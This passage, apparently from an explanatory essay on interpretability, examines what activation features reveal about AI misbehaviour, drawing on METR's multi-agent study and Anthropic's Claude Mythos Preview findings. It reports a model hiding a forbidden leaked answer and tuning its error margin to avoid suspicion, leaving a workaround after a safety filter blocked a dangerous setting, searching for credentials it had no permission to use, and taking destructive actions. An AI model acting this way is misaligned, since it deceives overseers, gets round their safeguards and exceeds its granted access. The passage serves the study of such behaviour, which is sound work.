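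Rerunning the agents in changed circumstances would be a better test of their motives. Researchers could truthfully tell them that the scorer doesn't read transcripts. An agent whose only goal is to pass should then submit its flag and stop, while one whose goal is to help the group might continue. METR couldn't try this on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted even its own researchers' access. The final analysis used transcripts and messages, not the agents' activations, and how training had produced the behaviour was outside its scope.

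### Feature readings during misbehaviour

Anthropic examined activations during misbehaviour by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this answer without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error around the number, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

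Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the broad search and concluded that it was an accident, though from the actions alone it could have been a deliberate trick. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Features for strategic manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose its margin of error.

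The later readings add little support for the conclusion, because the model had practically written down that it was hiding something. The reading during the search is more useful, because the model's actions don't show whether what happened then was an accident. But it is limited evidence of an accident, because the researchers trained their feature-finding network on a single middle layer and don't report how often it misses deliberate cheating.

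In another episode, internal evidence changed the interpretation more. A safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a program. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then left a place where the user could add the setting later. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. On their own, these activations suggest that the model knew it was doing something wrong.

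Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a tool similar to the activation oracle in the audits. According to its descriptions, the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model's getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The verbaliser's descriptions can contain made-up details, so this evidence isn't conclusive either. Still, the episode is a real example of Chalmers's point that an active concept doesn't reveal the model's attitude toward it.

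Steering also had an unexpected effect in a session where the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, and it often stopped and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model didn't consider looking for credentials and worked by ordinary means. Someone who saw the feature active during the search might have thought it was driving the behaviour, even though strengthening it reduced the searching.

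In Anthropic's tests on destructive actions, steering the model toward calm, positive emotions made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering it toward caution or frustration had the opposite effect. These results suggest that the model took many such actions because it didn't stop to consider the risks, rather than because it wanted to cause damage. Anthropic speculates that the credential search happened for a similar reason, because the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. Both explanations are closer to mistaken pursuit of the intended goal than to pursuit of an unintended one.

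The company's summary in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the features indicated that the model was aware of deception even where its outputs and reasoning left this ambiguous. This helps rule out innocent misunderstandings, but it doesn't identify the purpose of the deception. A model could hide a leaked answer to please the user, get a high score or avoid correction.

### The missing evidence about plans

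None of these investigations decoded a plan from activations. Unlike the "rabbit" features in Haiku's couplet, a feature for "strategic manipulation" doesn't specify any later step.

The episode with the leaked answer would be a good place to look for a plan. Researchers could test whether the activations already represented a wider margin of error before the model wrote anything about suspicion. They could then weaken the features for avoiding suspicion and see whether the margin narrowed. Anthropic reports neither test for this episode.

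The practical difficulties are much greater for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the plans researchers have found inside language models usually extend over a few words, while many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The agents also wrote their plans in their reasoning and in messages to one another, so nobody doubted that they were planning. Finding the same plans in their activations would have done little to show which explanation was right. The investigators needed evidence about what the agents would have done if the scorer, the instructions or the other agents had been different.
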